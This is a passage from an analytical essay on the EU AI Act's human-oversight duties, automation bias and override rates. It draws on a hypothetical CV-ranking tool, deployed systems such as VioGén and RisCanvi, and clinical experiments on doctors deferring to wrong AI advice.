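According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. It does not limit how many cases an overseer handles in a day, unless a court decides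 that "necessary support" includes enough time.

### A tool that ranks CVs

Suppose a software company sells a CV-ranking tool to a supermarket chain. Four hundred people apply to manage a store, and a recruiter sees the twenty the tool ranks highest. The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides such a process into five stages. The software extracts information from each CV, converts it into numbers, scores it against the job description and produces a shortlist. A person then makes the final decision. An error at any of the first four stages can put a good applicant in 250th place, for example if the software misreads a two-column CV. The recruiter could check all twenty shortlisted CVs perfectly and never find that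 applicant. An override button next to each name on the shortlist would not help either, because wrongly excluded applicants do not appear there.

The Act does not prescribe particular features for such a tool. The table shows one reasonable way to apply its general wording.

| The recruiter must be able to | The provider could supply | The employer could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool and spot anomalies | Error rates for different kinds of CV and applicant, and a warning when the software cannot read a document | Training on the tool, and regular practice at sorting CVs by hand |
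| Remain aware of automation bias | A screen that does not present the score as a verdict | A workload that leaves time to read CVs |
| Interpret a score | A plain account of what the score measures, such as similarity to the job description, which is different from likely performance | A colleague who can answer questions about odd results |
| Override a ranking | A way to open any of the 400 applications and move it onto the shortlist | Authority to do so without a manager's approval |
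| Stop the tool | A control that turns off the ranking and lists applications by date | Enough staff to sort applications without it |

The requirement in the last row may be the most expensive to meet. If the chain has cut its recruitment team because the tool does most of the sorting, the recruiter can press the stop button but then has 400 unsorted applications and nobody to help read them. The chain must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them, which at least gives them a reason to ask about a strange rejection.

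The provider may not fully understand the tool either. Punzi and colleagues worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to examine recruitment tools built on another company's general-purpose AI model. The provider selling the recruitment tool is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but it may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The employer's recruiter then has to interpret scores that the provider cannot fully explain.

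A recruiter with good information can still be unsure whether to intervene. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow from Langer and colleagues, the provider promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the process selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. With so few applicants, however, selecting one more woman would raise the figure to 100%. The provider's threshold also does not settle whether the result is lawful, because EU courts judge discrimination more by context than by statistics. Even after interpreting the output correctly, as Article 14(4) requires, the recruiter still has to judge whether the result is lawful.

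### A result, or the conditions for one?

If the recruiter approves every shortlist for a year and misses every applicant the tool wrongly rejected, it is unclear whether anyone has broken the law.

On a narrow reading, human oversight can comply with Articles 14 and 26 even if it fails to catch errors. Article 14 requires that people *can* oversee the system and that it has "enabled" them to do certain things. Article 26 requires that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, but an employer can provide all of these without its decisions improving. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects) or any other measure of success.

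A broader reading gives more weight to "effectively" and to the purpose in paragraph 2. Under this reading, if no recruiter could identify wrongly rejected applicants from the information on her screen, people cannot effectively oversee the tool, however thorough the manual is. Laux and Ruschemeier favour this reading, arguing that effectiveness is the legal standard and becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether the oversight measures achieved their goal.

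The wording best fits a position between these two. A provider does not breach Article 14 because one tired recruiter misses one applicant, but it should be in breach if competent recruiters who follow the instructions generally cannot find the errors that matter. The obvious way to find out whether they can is to watch recruiters use the tool on cases with known errors. Article 14 does not expressly require that test, so a provider may try to satisfy a regulator with a description of its interface instead.

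Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, doubts that regulators could tell whether oversight is effective. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, and points out that an outsider cannot see that ability. An inspector can see that the supermarket chain appointed a recruiter and sent her on a course, but Bauer considers such procedures a poor proxy for the ability to override. The Amsterdam judges had the same difficulty with Uber's risk team, although they could ask about four particular dismissals.

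The Act also only partly settles when oversight must happen. The legal scholar Lena Enqvist raised this question in the title of her 2023 article on the draft Act, which includes "what, when and by whom?" In the final text, oversight of AI systems "during the period in which they are in use" could mean that the recruiter examines every shortlist, or that she audits a sample each month. An audit is better at exposing patterns, such as low rankings for older applicants, but comes too late to help this week's applicant. Corrêa and colleagues list among the Act's weaknesses the lack of provisions on the duration of oversight and on oversight at the level of the organisation.

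### The automation bias clause

Of Article 14's conditions for effective oversight, the one on automation bias does the least to ensure it, because an overseer can be fully aware of a bias and still have it. The Act requires only that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion that cited experiments and called for safe design and training to "overcome" it. They believe the clause is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, but they could not find out from the legislative history why the drafters chose only this one.

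Laux and Ruschemeier see a serious risk that providers could try to comply by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. They argue that the requirement of effective oversight should rule this out, and that providers have to take measures that actually make the bias less likely. How well warnings do that has to be tested in experiments, because legal interpretation can't settle it.

They also object that the clause places the duty on the provider, when the employer should bear it instead or at least share it. Psychologists have linked automation bias to interface design, workload, tiredness, training, task complexity and whether people must answer for the outcome. The supermarket chain controls almost all of these except the interface and the instructions, which the provider of the CV tool controls. Yet Article 26, which covers the employer's duties, does not mention automation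 bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that if the bias is important enough to appear in Article 14, the "necessary" training and support under Article 26 should include whatever the employer can do to make staff aware of it. That reading is plausible, but an employer could reply that the legislators could have mentioned automation bias in Article 26, as they did in Article 14, and did not.

Proving a breach would be hard. Awareness is a state of mind, so Laux and Ruschemeier suggest treating biased decisions as evidence that the provider or deployer failed to create that awareness. But a single decision rarely shows bias, since a recruiter who follows the tool may simply agree with it. An investigator would need many decisions and would have to know which were wrong. In hiring that is often impossible, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed. Re-enacting the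 process as an experiment would probably cost too much for an ordinary case.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts will have to rely on expert witnesses to review the conditions in which the overseer worked. An expert could read the training materials and check the time stamps in the logs. If the recruiter regularly approved twenty names in under a minute, that would be good evidence that she was not reading the CVs. It would not show whether the cause was the interface or the workload, and the provider would blame the workload while the employer blamed the interface.

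The clause also warns only against trusting the tool too much, although a recruiter can also trust it too little. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will protect themselves by designing systems that encourage people to overrule good outputs, for example by displaying doubts about their reliability. This would harm employers and the applicants who lost a place they deserved. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have accepted this, preferring human errors to errors that shift power to a machine. If so, that preference fits poorly with the purpose in paragraph 2, because a wrongly rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether the recruiter or the software made the error.

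Complying with the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with the GDPR. Suppose the chain buys a tool that meets Article 14 and assigns a trained recruiter with full authority to overrule it. If she draws strongly on the scores, the scoring may still be a solely automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment. Laux and Ruschemeier reach this conclusion because the AI Act regulates how the two companies set up oversight, whereas the Court of Justice looked at what determined the outcome.

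### The case for a flexible duty

The overseer is a secondary safeguard, though these criticisms can make her sound like the main one. Articles 9 to 15 also require providers to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, explain the system to deployers, and make it accurate and robust. A provider that followed them would have looked for problems in how the system handles two-column CVs and older applicants before a recruiter saw a shortlist. On this view, oversight deals with the risks that remain, and it is unfair to judge it as if it had to catch every problem.

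The duty is also proportionate. The same article governs exam scoring, border control and surgical robots, and a precise rule for one, such as a minimum reading time per case, would be absurd for another. Even Laux and Ruschemeier accept that prescribing measures against automation bias in advance for every use would miss important differences in context.

They propose putting the detail into technical standards. The standard on oversight would refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the duty changes with the evidence. It would cover other biases as well as automation bias, and ideally bind deployers as well as providers. They suggest that the "gold standard" might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but expect legislators and standards bodies to object to the cost. A cheaper alternative would be a checklist of the bias's causes and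 remedies that psychologists had verified.

The argument from proportionality is convincing. The argument that oversight only handles leftover risks is weaker than it looks, because the errors that survive careful engineering tend to be the rare ones that people are worst at catching. Missing them may be acceptable if they do little harm, but the provider should not assume in its risk assessment that the human overseer will catch them.

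### Dates, guidelines and standards

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems, including the CV tool, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates for the deployer's duties. The official consolidated text marks no changes to the wording of Article 14.

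The Act has a grace period for systems already on the market when the duties begin, and Cuatrecasas notes that the Omnibus clarified its scope. In general, the high-risk rules apply to such a system only after its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that updates its ranking model every few months will therefore have a strong incentive to describe each update as minor.

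The European Commission has not yet explained what it considers effective oversight. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, after missing a February deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The draft covers only which systems are high-risk, and leaves the requirements for those systems and the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines.

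Classification can determine whether Article 14 applies. Article 6(3) lets a provider decide for itself that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that automation bias can lead people to defer to a supporting tool until its output in effect determines the decision, and that a system exempted this way escapes Article 14 altogether. Bauer reads the draft guidelines as closing part of this gap, because under them adding a person does not make a system low-risk if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. The CV tool would probably not qualify anyway, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people.

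Harmonised European standards are late too. Once the Official Journal has listed a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

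The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has reached a public draft. DIN, the German standards body, invited comments on it until 7 October 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). In mid-2025, Corrêa and colleagues reported that the International Organization for Standardization was also developing guidelines on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. Those guidelines are meant for organisations of every type, but following an international document does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

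The European draft may not contain what Laux and Ruschemeier hoped for on employers. DIN says the draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector. A standard with that scope could specify how the maker of the CV tool should design its screen and what its instructions should contain, but is less likely to specify how many shortlists a supermarket recruiter can properly review in a day.

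## Rubber-stamping and what override rates can show

An overseer's override rate, the share of all outputs that she changes or rejects, is the easiest thing to measure about her work, since any system that logs decisions can produce it. In the best-known public systems, the rate is about 5% or lower. Critics take such a figure as proof of rubber-stamping and agencies take it as proof that the system works well, but the rate alone is not enough to settle who is right.

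### Agreement for a reason

Suppose two benefits officers each approve all eighty of an algorithm's recommendations in one day. One opens every tax record and the other opens none. If the algorithm made no mistakes that day, both officers decided every case correctly and their approvals look identical. If one recommendation in fifty is wrong on average, about a fifth of working days would be free of mistakes. But the careful officer might have changed a wrong recommendation, so what she found in the files justifies her agreement. The other officer would have approved it, so that officer is rubber-stamping.

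The same ambiguity affects whole organisations. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, either the model is strong or the review is "ceremonial". The EDPS regards a process as equivalent to an automated one if the operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it.

An officer may approve every recommendation because she knows the algorithm is right more often than she is. This can be a sensible way to get accurate decisions, and it is sometimes more accurate than conscientious review. But it is still rubber-stamping, because nothing in a file could change her answer, and an applicant with unusual circumstances gets no more consideration than if no officer were involved.

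### Agreement in the field

Poland's job centres used a profiling algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to training, subsidised jobs and other help. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that caseworkers had the final say but changed fewer than 4% of the profiles. The job centres were understaffed, and caseworkers had to write a justification only if they changed the algorithm's choice, so disagreeing took more work than agreeing. A later government withdrew the system after the Constitutional Tribunal found fault with its legal basis for processing personal data.

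A proven record is unlikely to explain why Polish caseworkers agreed with the algorithm. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, nobody ran a statistical analysis to match the profiles to people's needs. The developers adjusted the formula until it put roughly 60% of people in the middle group and 20% in each of the other two, and the ministry later quietly changed the split to 70% in the middle and 15% in each of the others.

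But the 4% also understates how often caseworkers overruled the algorithm. They entered 16 of the 24 answers it used, and some chose answers to get the profile they wanted. These cases are logged as agreement even though the caseworker overruled the algorithm. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, attributes the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professional factors and technology, as well as to the cognitive limits that most earlier research had examined.

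Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as reoffending, and its estimates inform decisions on leave and parole. About a hundred "validators" check whether the tool's risk level fits the information their colleagues entered, and they are free to disagree with it. An official quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* estimated that they keep the tool's level in at least 95% of cases. Staff seem to struggle with their workload. Assessments expire after six months, and Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners...* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. RisCanvi was still in use in February 2025, when the Catalan government was planning an update.

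The best evidence that this agreement is justified comes from Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied the Catalan tool and describes it as about as accurate as human experts. But equal accuracy would not by itself produce 95% agreement. Two assessors who each get 70% of yes-or-no cases right, and whose mistakes are unrelated, agree only 58% of the time. Validators work from the same file as the tool, so they will make many of the same mistakes. But Castillo also found that the tool tends to be more lenient than experts, so experts judging alone would rate some inmates as riskier than the tool does. Agreement this high therefore suggests that the score influences the validators.

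The override rate is similar for VioGén, a Spanish police system, but the consequences are graver. When a woman reports abuse by a partner or former partner, an officer answers questions about the case, and the software scores her risk of further violence. The score largely determines what protection she gets. Officials quoted in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) said officers accept about 95% of the scores, although the police train them to overrule a score when the evidence warrants it. In some places one officer is responsible for more than a hundred victims.

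The 95% figure may be old. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study and adds that officers can raise a score by hand. Eticas, a Spanish foundation, gives the same figure in its external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. An extract from the audit in the AI Incident Database says officers raise the score even less often when they feel overworked. Spain's interior ministry dismissed the audit because it relied on only 31 interviews, elDiario.es reported.

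Sanz Gallardo (2026) argues in *AI that suggests solutions* that a VioGén score works as a decision made in advance. It anchors the officer's view of the case and comes with a set of police measures attached. More time on a case does not necessarily reduce the score's influence. In 2016, police near Seville interviewed Stefany González Escarraman for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge then refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later.

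The New York Times examined the killings of 98 women whom VioGén had assessed and found that the system had scored 55 of them (56%) as negligible or low risk. Women with those scores made up 83% of active cases, so the scores seem to carry some information about risk. The comparison is rough, partly because women with higher scores received more protection. The ministry credits VioGén with helping to cut repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15%.

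Spain still uses VioGén. It introduced a new version in October 2024 (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025), which requires more information about each victim and can no longer classify anyone as facing no risk (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The system had 102,937 active cases at the end of May 2026, about 85% of them at the lowest remaining level (Spain's Ministry of the Interior, *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género*, 2026).

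Review time can sometimes reveal rubber-stamping when an override rate cannot. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents, that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors had the authority to decide otherwise but signed off denials in batches. Cigna defended the system as a way to speed up payment, and it is unclear how far its practice has changed since. The figures cover only denials, so they give no override rate, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer exercised judgement, as the five hours in Seville show.

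Staff do not defer everywhere. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in an American child welfare agency. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. People who ignore a score can still agree with it often, because the facts lead them to the same answer, and only a record of their reasoning can show that they ignored it.

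### The same override rate, different results

The effect of review is easiest to calculate for a yes-or-no decision, because changing a wrong output always makes it right and changing a right output always makes it wrong. Three rates determine the result:

- *e* is the system's error rate.
- *h* is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects.
- *f* is the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes.

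After review, the remaining errors are the wrong outputs she missed plus the right ones she spoiled:

error rate after review = e(1 − h) + f(1 − e)

Her override rate adds up her good and bad changes:

override rate = eh + f(1 − e)

Suppose the benefits algorithm decides 1,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 50 errors. An officer with a catch rate of 60% corrects 30 and misses 20. If her false override rate is 3%, she also makes an average of 28.5 of the 950 correct decisions wrong. In total she overrides 58.5 cases, and the number of errors falls from 50 to 48.5. At eighty files a day, the review takes her twelve and a half days.

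Other people could produce the same override rate with very different results:

| Who overrides 58.5 of the 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer who finds every error | 50 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| The officer in the example | 30 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| Someone choosing cases at random | 2.9 | 55.6 | about 103 |

Without review, there would be 50 errors. An auditor who knows only the 5.85% override rate cannot tell whether review removed most of the errors or doubled them.

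Review reduces errors when the officer corrects more decisions than she spoils:

h·e > f(1 − e)

In other words, more than half of her overrides must be right. In the example, about 51% are. An agency can check this by re-examining only the cases she changed. That takes much less work than re-examining all 1,000, but it will not find the errors she missed.

An overseer cannot correct more cases than she changes, so the override rate puts an upper limit on the share of cases she corrected. In Catalonia, according to a 2014 official report cited by AlgorithmWatch, RisCanvi had rated 77% of the inmates who later reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. If medium and high ratings count as predictions that an inmate will reoffend, and low ratings as predictions that he won't, between 23% and 43% of the ratings were wrong. Validators who changed 5% of ratings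 could have corrected at most about 22% of those errors. The figures come from different years, and no human could have foreseen all the errors. But some may have followed a pattern that an experienced validator could spot. A later audit described by Euronews (2024) found that the tool failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend.

### Why better systems are harder to improve

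As the system's error rate falls, the officer has fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions that she could wrongly override. In the next table, her catch rate stays at 60% and her false override rate stays at 3%.

| Errors per 1,000 before review | Errors after review | Highest false override rate at which she still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 104 | 15% |
| 50 | 48.5 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 33.7 | 0.6% |

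The officer nearly halves the number of errors when the system is poor, but more than triples it when the system is good. If only 1% of the system's outputs are wrong, she reduces the total number of errors only if she wrongly overrides fewer than about six in every thousand correct ones.

In practice, her rates would change with how common errors are. When errors are rare, people miss a larger share of them, which makes matters worse, but they probably also challenge fewer correct outputs, which helps. Experimental results are consistent with the arithmetic. Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, in which adding people to an AI system reduced performance when the AI outperformed them, while the combination did better when it did not.

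Reviewers are most likely to outperform a good system when they have information the system lacks. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a study of child welfare screening in which results improved when staff could consider additional information and override the score. Staff were better able to do this when they had experience of deciding without the system.

The formula also weights all errors equally. If correcting an error prevents *k* times as much harm as a false override causes, review does more good than harm when k·h·e > f(1 − e). With *k* at ten and an error rate of 1%, the officer could wrongly override up to 6% of correct decisions and still do more good than harm. A police officer who raises a VioGén score may cause an unnecessary patrol or prevent a killing, so he should raise scores even when he is probably wrong. But patrols are limited, and a commander in Seville told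 The New York Times that his force could not protect every victim.

The formula overstates the overseer's performance when a decision has more than two possible answers. For example, a Polish caseworker who rejected an incorrect profile could still choose another incorrect one.

### Agreement as a warning sign

Regulators treat very high agreement between reviewers and a system as a reason for suspicion. The EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default" where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation should then treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and apply effective oversight. The EDPS offers this as design advice, not as a legal interpretation. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office goes further in its AI guidance, stating that the law may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot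 show that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

The condition about genuine assessment is essential, because an officer who assesses cases well may still agree with the algorithm almost every time. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 1% of cases, and an excellent officer catches 60% of the errors while wrongly overriding only 0.5% of the correct decisions. She cuts the errors in 1,000 cases from 10 to about 9. She also agrees with the algorithm 98.9% of the time, so she would look worse than the Spanish police if judged on agreement alone.

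A manager might tell her to override at least 5% of cases. She has already changed every decision she thought was wrong, so she would have to override another 39 that she thought were right. Nearly all of those decisions are right, so if she picks the 39 at random, the errors rise from about 9 to about 48. The agency would have better evidence of human involvement, but it would also make more than five times as many wrong decisions. An informal expectation that reviewers should "show independence" could have a similar effect. Pressure against overriding also distorts the override rate, as in Poland, where reviewers had to give a written reason only when they disagreed with the system.

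A low override rate works better as a reason to investigate than as a target. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend tracking the quality of overrides, the time spent per case, and how many planted errors reviewers detect. Changes in the override rate can be more informative than its level. If officers override 5% of scores in quiet weeks and 2% in busy ones, while the mix of cases stays the same, the rate drops because they have less time to disagree with the software, not because the software has become more accurate.

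## Deference to wrong recommendations

An agency seldom knows what share of the system's errors its officers catch, because it seldom knows which outputs were wrong. Researchers can measure this share in experiments, because they either plant the errors or use cases with known answers. Most recent experiments have tested doctors, who tend to do worse with wrong advice than they would have done alone. The share of wrong advice they catch varies from about a fifth to two-thirds. The best field evidence, from a child abuse hotline, is more encouraging.

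### Silence and bad advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured errors of omission and errors of commission separately in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Their participants flew a simple flight simulation. Some watched the gauges unaided, while others also had a computer that monitored them and recommended actions. The gauges were always right, but the computer was occasionally wrong.

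People who had the computer missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, whereas people without it missed about 3%. When the computer made a wrong recommendation, participants followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

A single tool can cause errors of both omission and commission, and they harm different people. An officer who relies on an algorithm to flag suspicious benefits claims will pay a fraudulent claim that it misses and stop payments to an honest person whose claim it wrongly flags. Older software for reading mammograms marked only suspicious areas. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites evidence that the software's incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. Many newer systems give a verdict on every case, so a doctor who misses a disease because the system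 reported "normal" has followed wrong advice. The experiments below therefore mostly measure errors of commission.

### Following advice and being misled by it

A doctor who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone. To tell whether the advice caused the mistake, researchers need the same people, or randomly assigned groups, to judge cases with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. The judgments made without advice are the baseline for measuring how much wrong advice harms and correct advice helps. Some well-known experiments compare only wrong advice with correct advice, so the difference they measure is the harm and the benefit added together.

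Counting every agreement with a wrong recommendation as deference can greatly overstate how often people defer, because some would have been wrong without the AI. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists read the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them (78%). In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 were changes from right to wrong, compared with 477 changes from wrong to right across the whole trial.

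Those 12 still matter because the pathologists had been right unaided in at most 39 of the 120 readings. Wrong advice therefore made them miss at least 31% of the correct answers they would otherwise have given. The AI did little damage overall because it was rarely wrong and most of its errors were in cases that people also found hard.

### The mammography experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the landmark experiment on deference to medical AI. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

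Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

The experiment did not test readers without suggestions. An inexperienced reader might have scored 60% alone, in which case correct suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. The 60-point drop is an upper bound on the harm from wrong suggestions only if correct ones did not lower accuracy, which seems a safe assumption. The 19.8% rate at which readers caught wrong suggestions does not depend on an unaided baseline.

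### Heart sounds and a failing AI

A newer experiment tested whether doctors notice a system getting worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations to be correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

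Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. In the last block, 52% of this group's final answers were correct, against 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first, although the researchers had expected the group to resist wrong advice better. The group's initial answers had not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks. These participants often had the right answer and gave it up. With 24 people in each group, the result is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it does not support the idea that judging first is enough to prevent deference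 to wrong advice.

One explanation is what the participants believed about the AI. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants' confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the system, and tentatively suggest that they doubted themselves instead of the AI. This would be reasonable given the information they had, since a doctor who keeps disagreeing with a system she believes to be 96% accurate has good grounds to doubt her own hearing. A vendor's impressive accuracy figure could have the same effect in a hospital long after it has stopped being true.

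Whether the participants were good overseers depends on the comparison. In the first block, they were less accurate than the AI alone, so their review made a good system worse. In the later blocks, they corrected some of the AI's errors and were more accurate than it was, but they were less accurate than people working without it. A regulator who checked only whether human review improved on the AI would approve the oversight in those blocks, even though patients would have been better off without the AI.

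### Knee scans, where review worked

Oversight can work even when people defer to wrong advice. Researchers in Beijing asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to check 200 MRI scans for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. Each clinician read every scan twice, two weeks apart, once with a real AI system and once without it. The researchers randomised which came first.

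There were 8,000 pairs of readings. From the published percentages, the errors come out roughly as follows:

| Who made the diagnosis | Errors in 8,000 readings |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 1,020 |
| The AI alone | 730 |
| Clinicians with the AI | 290 |

The clinicians gave the right diagnosis in about 67% of the readings in which the AI was wrong, and rejected its diagnosis in fewer than 1% of those in which it was right. They corrected most of its errors and added few of their own, as effective oversight should.

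In 132 readings, clinicians also switched from a diagnosis they had got right alone to the AI's wrong one, and these switches made up 45.5% of the errors that remained. Where the AI was wrong, clinicians would have been right about 77% of the time without it. They lost some accuracy on those cases but gained far more on the rest. The result favours a product that some of the researchers helped to develop and patent, but the study's design is sound.

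Their reading times show that the orthopaedic doctors without specialist training in sports injuries were the ones relying on the AI. They took 16.1 seconds per scan unaided and 8.9 seconds with the AI, while the nine specialists took between eight and nine seconds either way. The non-specialists also gained the most accuracy, rising from 79% to 95.5%, but they were misled about three times as often per person as the specialists.

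The system displayed its confidence in each diagnosis, and the researchers had warned everybody not to rely on it when that confidence was low. Misleading advice was still most common when confidence was low. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, and one said its mistakes were obvious.

### Advice from a language model

A chatbot explains its answers in fluent prose, which could make a wrong answer easier to spot or more persuasive. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. The researchers gave one randomly chosen group error-free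 advice and inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's advice on three of the six cases.

Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and all of them had learned to question it. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The second group was also 18.3 percentage points less likely to put the correct diagnosis first. If the reasoning scores are averages over all six cases, and the flawed advice lowered them only on the three cases with errors, the drop in reasoning scores on those three would be about twice as large.

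Like the mammography experiment, this trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without a chatbot. It also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer models make fewer errors, but doctors may not catch a larger share of the errors that remain.

It is also unclear how much of this deference is specific to machines. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the diagnostic advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference* reports that inaccurate advice made doctors significantly less accurate whatever its label. The research team's own account, *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, concludes that the doctors could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice. If so, overseers' difficulty may start when they see any confident answer, whatever its source,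 and warning them only about trusting computers would address only part of the problem.

### The hotline and the faulty score

The strongest contrary evidence comes from people doing their real jobs. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child welfare hotline staff a tool that scored the risk to the children in each reported family from 1 to 20. Call workers decide whether to send someone to investigate. For the riskiest cases, the tool recommended investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline.

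The county later discovered that a fault had been distorting some scores, mainly because database queries returned zeros for families that did have a history. No ethics board would have let researchers introduce these errors deliberately. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with the workers' decisions.

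The workers did not simply follow the tool. If they had, cases with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of investigation, whether or not the score was correct. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of those with an underestimated score for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they sent led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others they sent, so the workers seem to have picked the right families.

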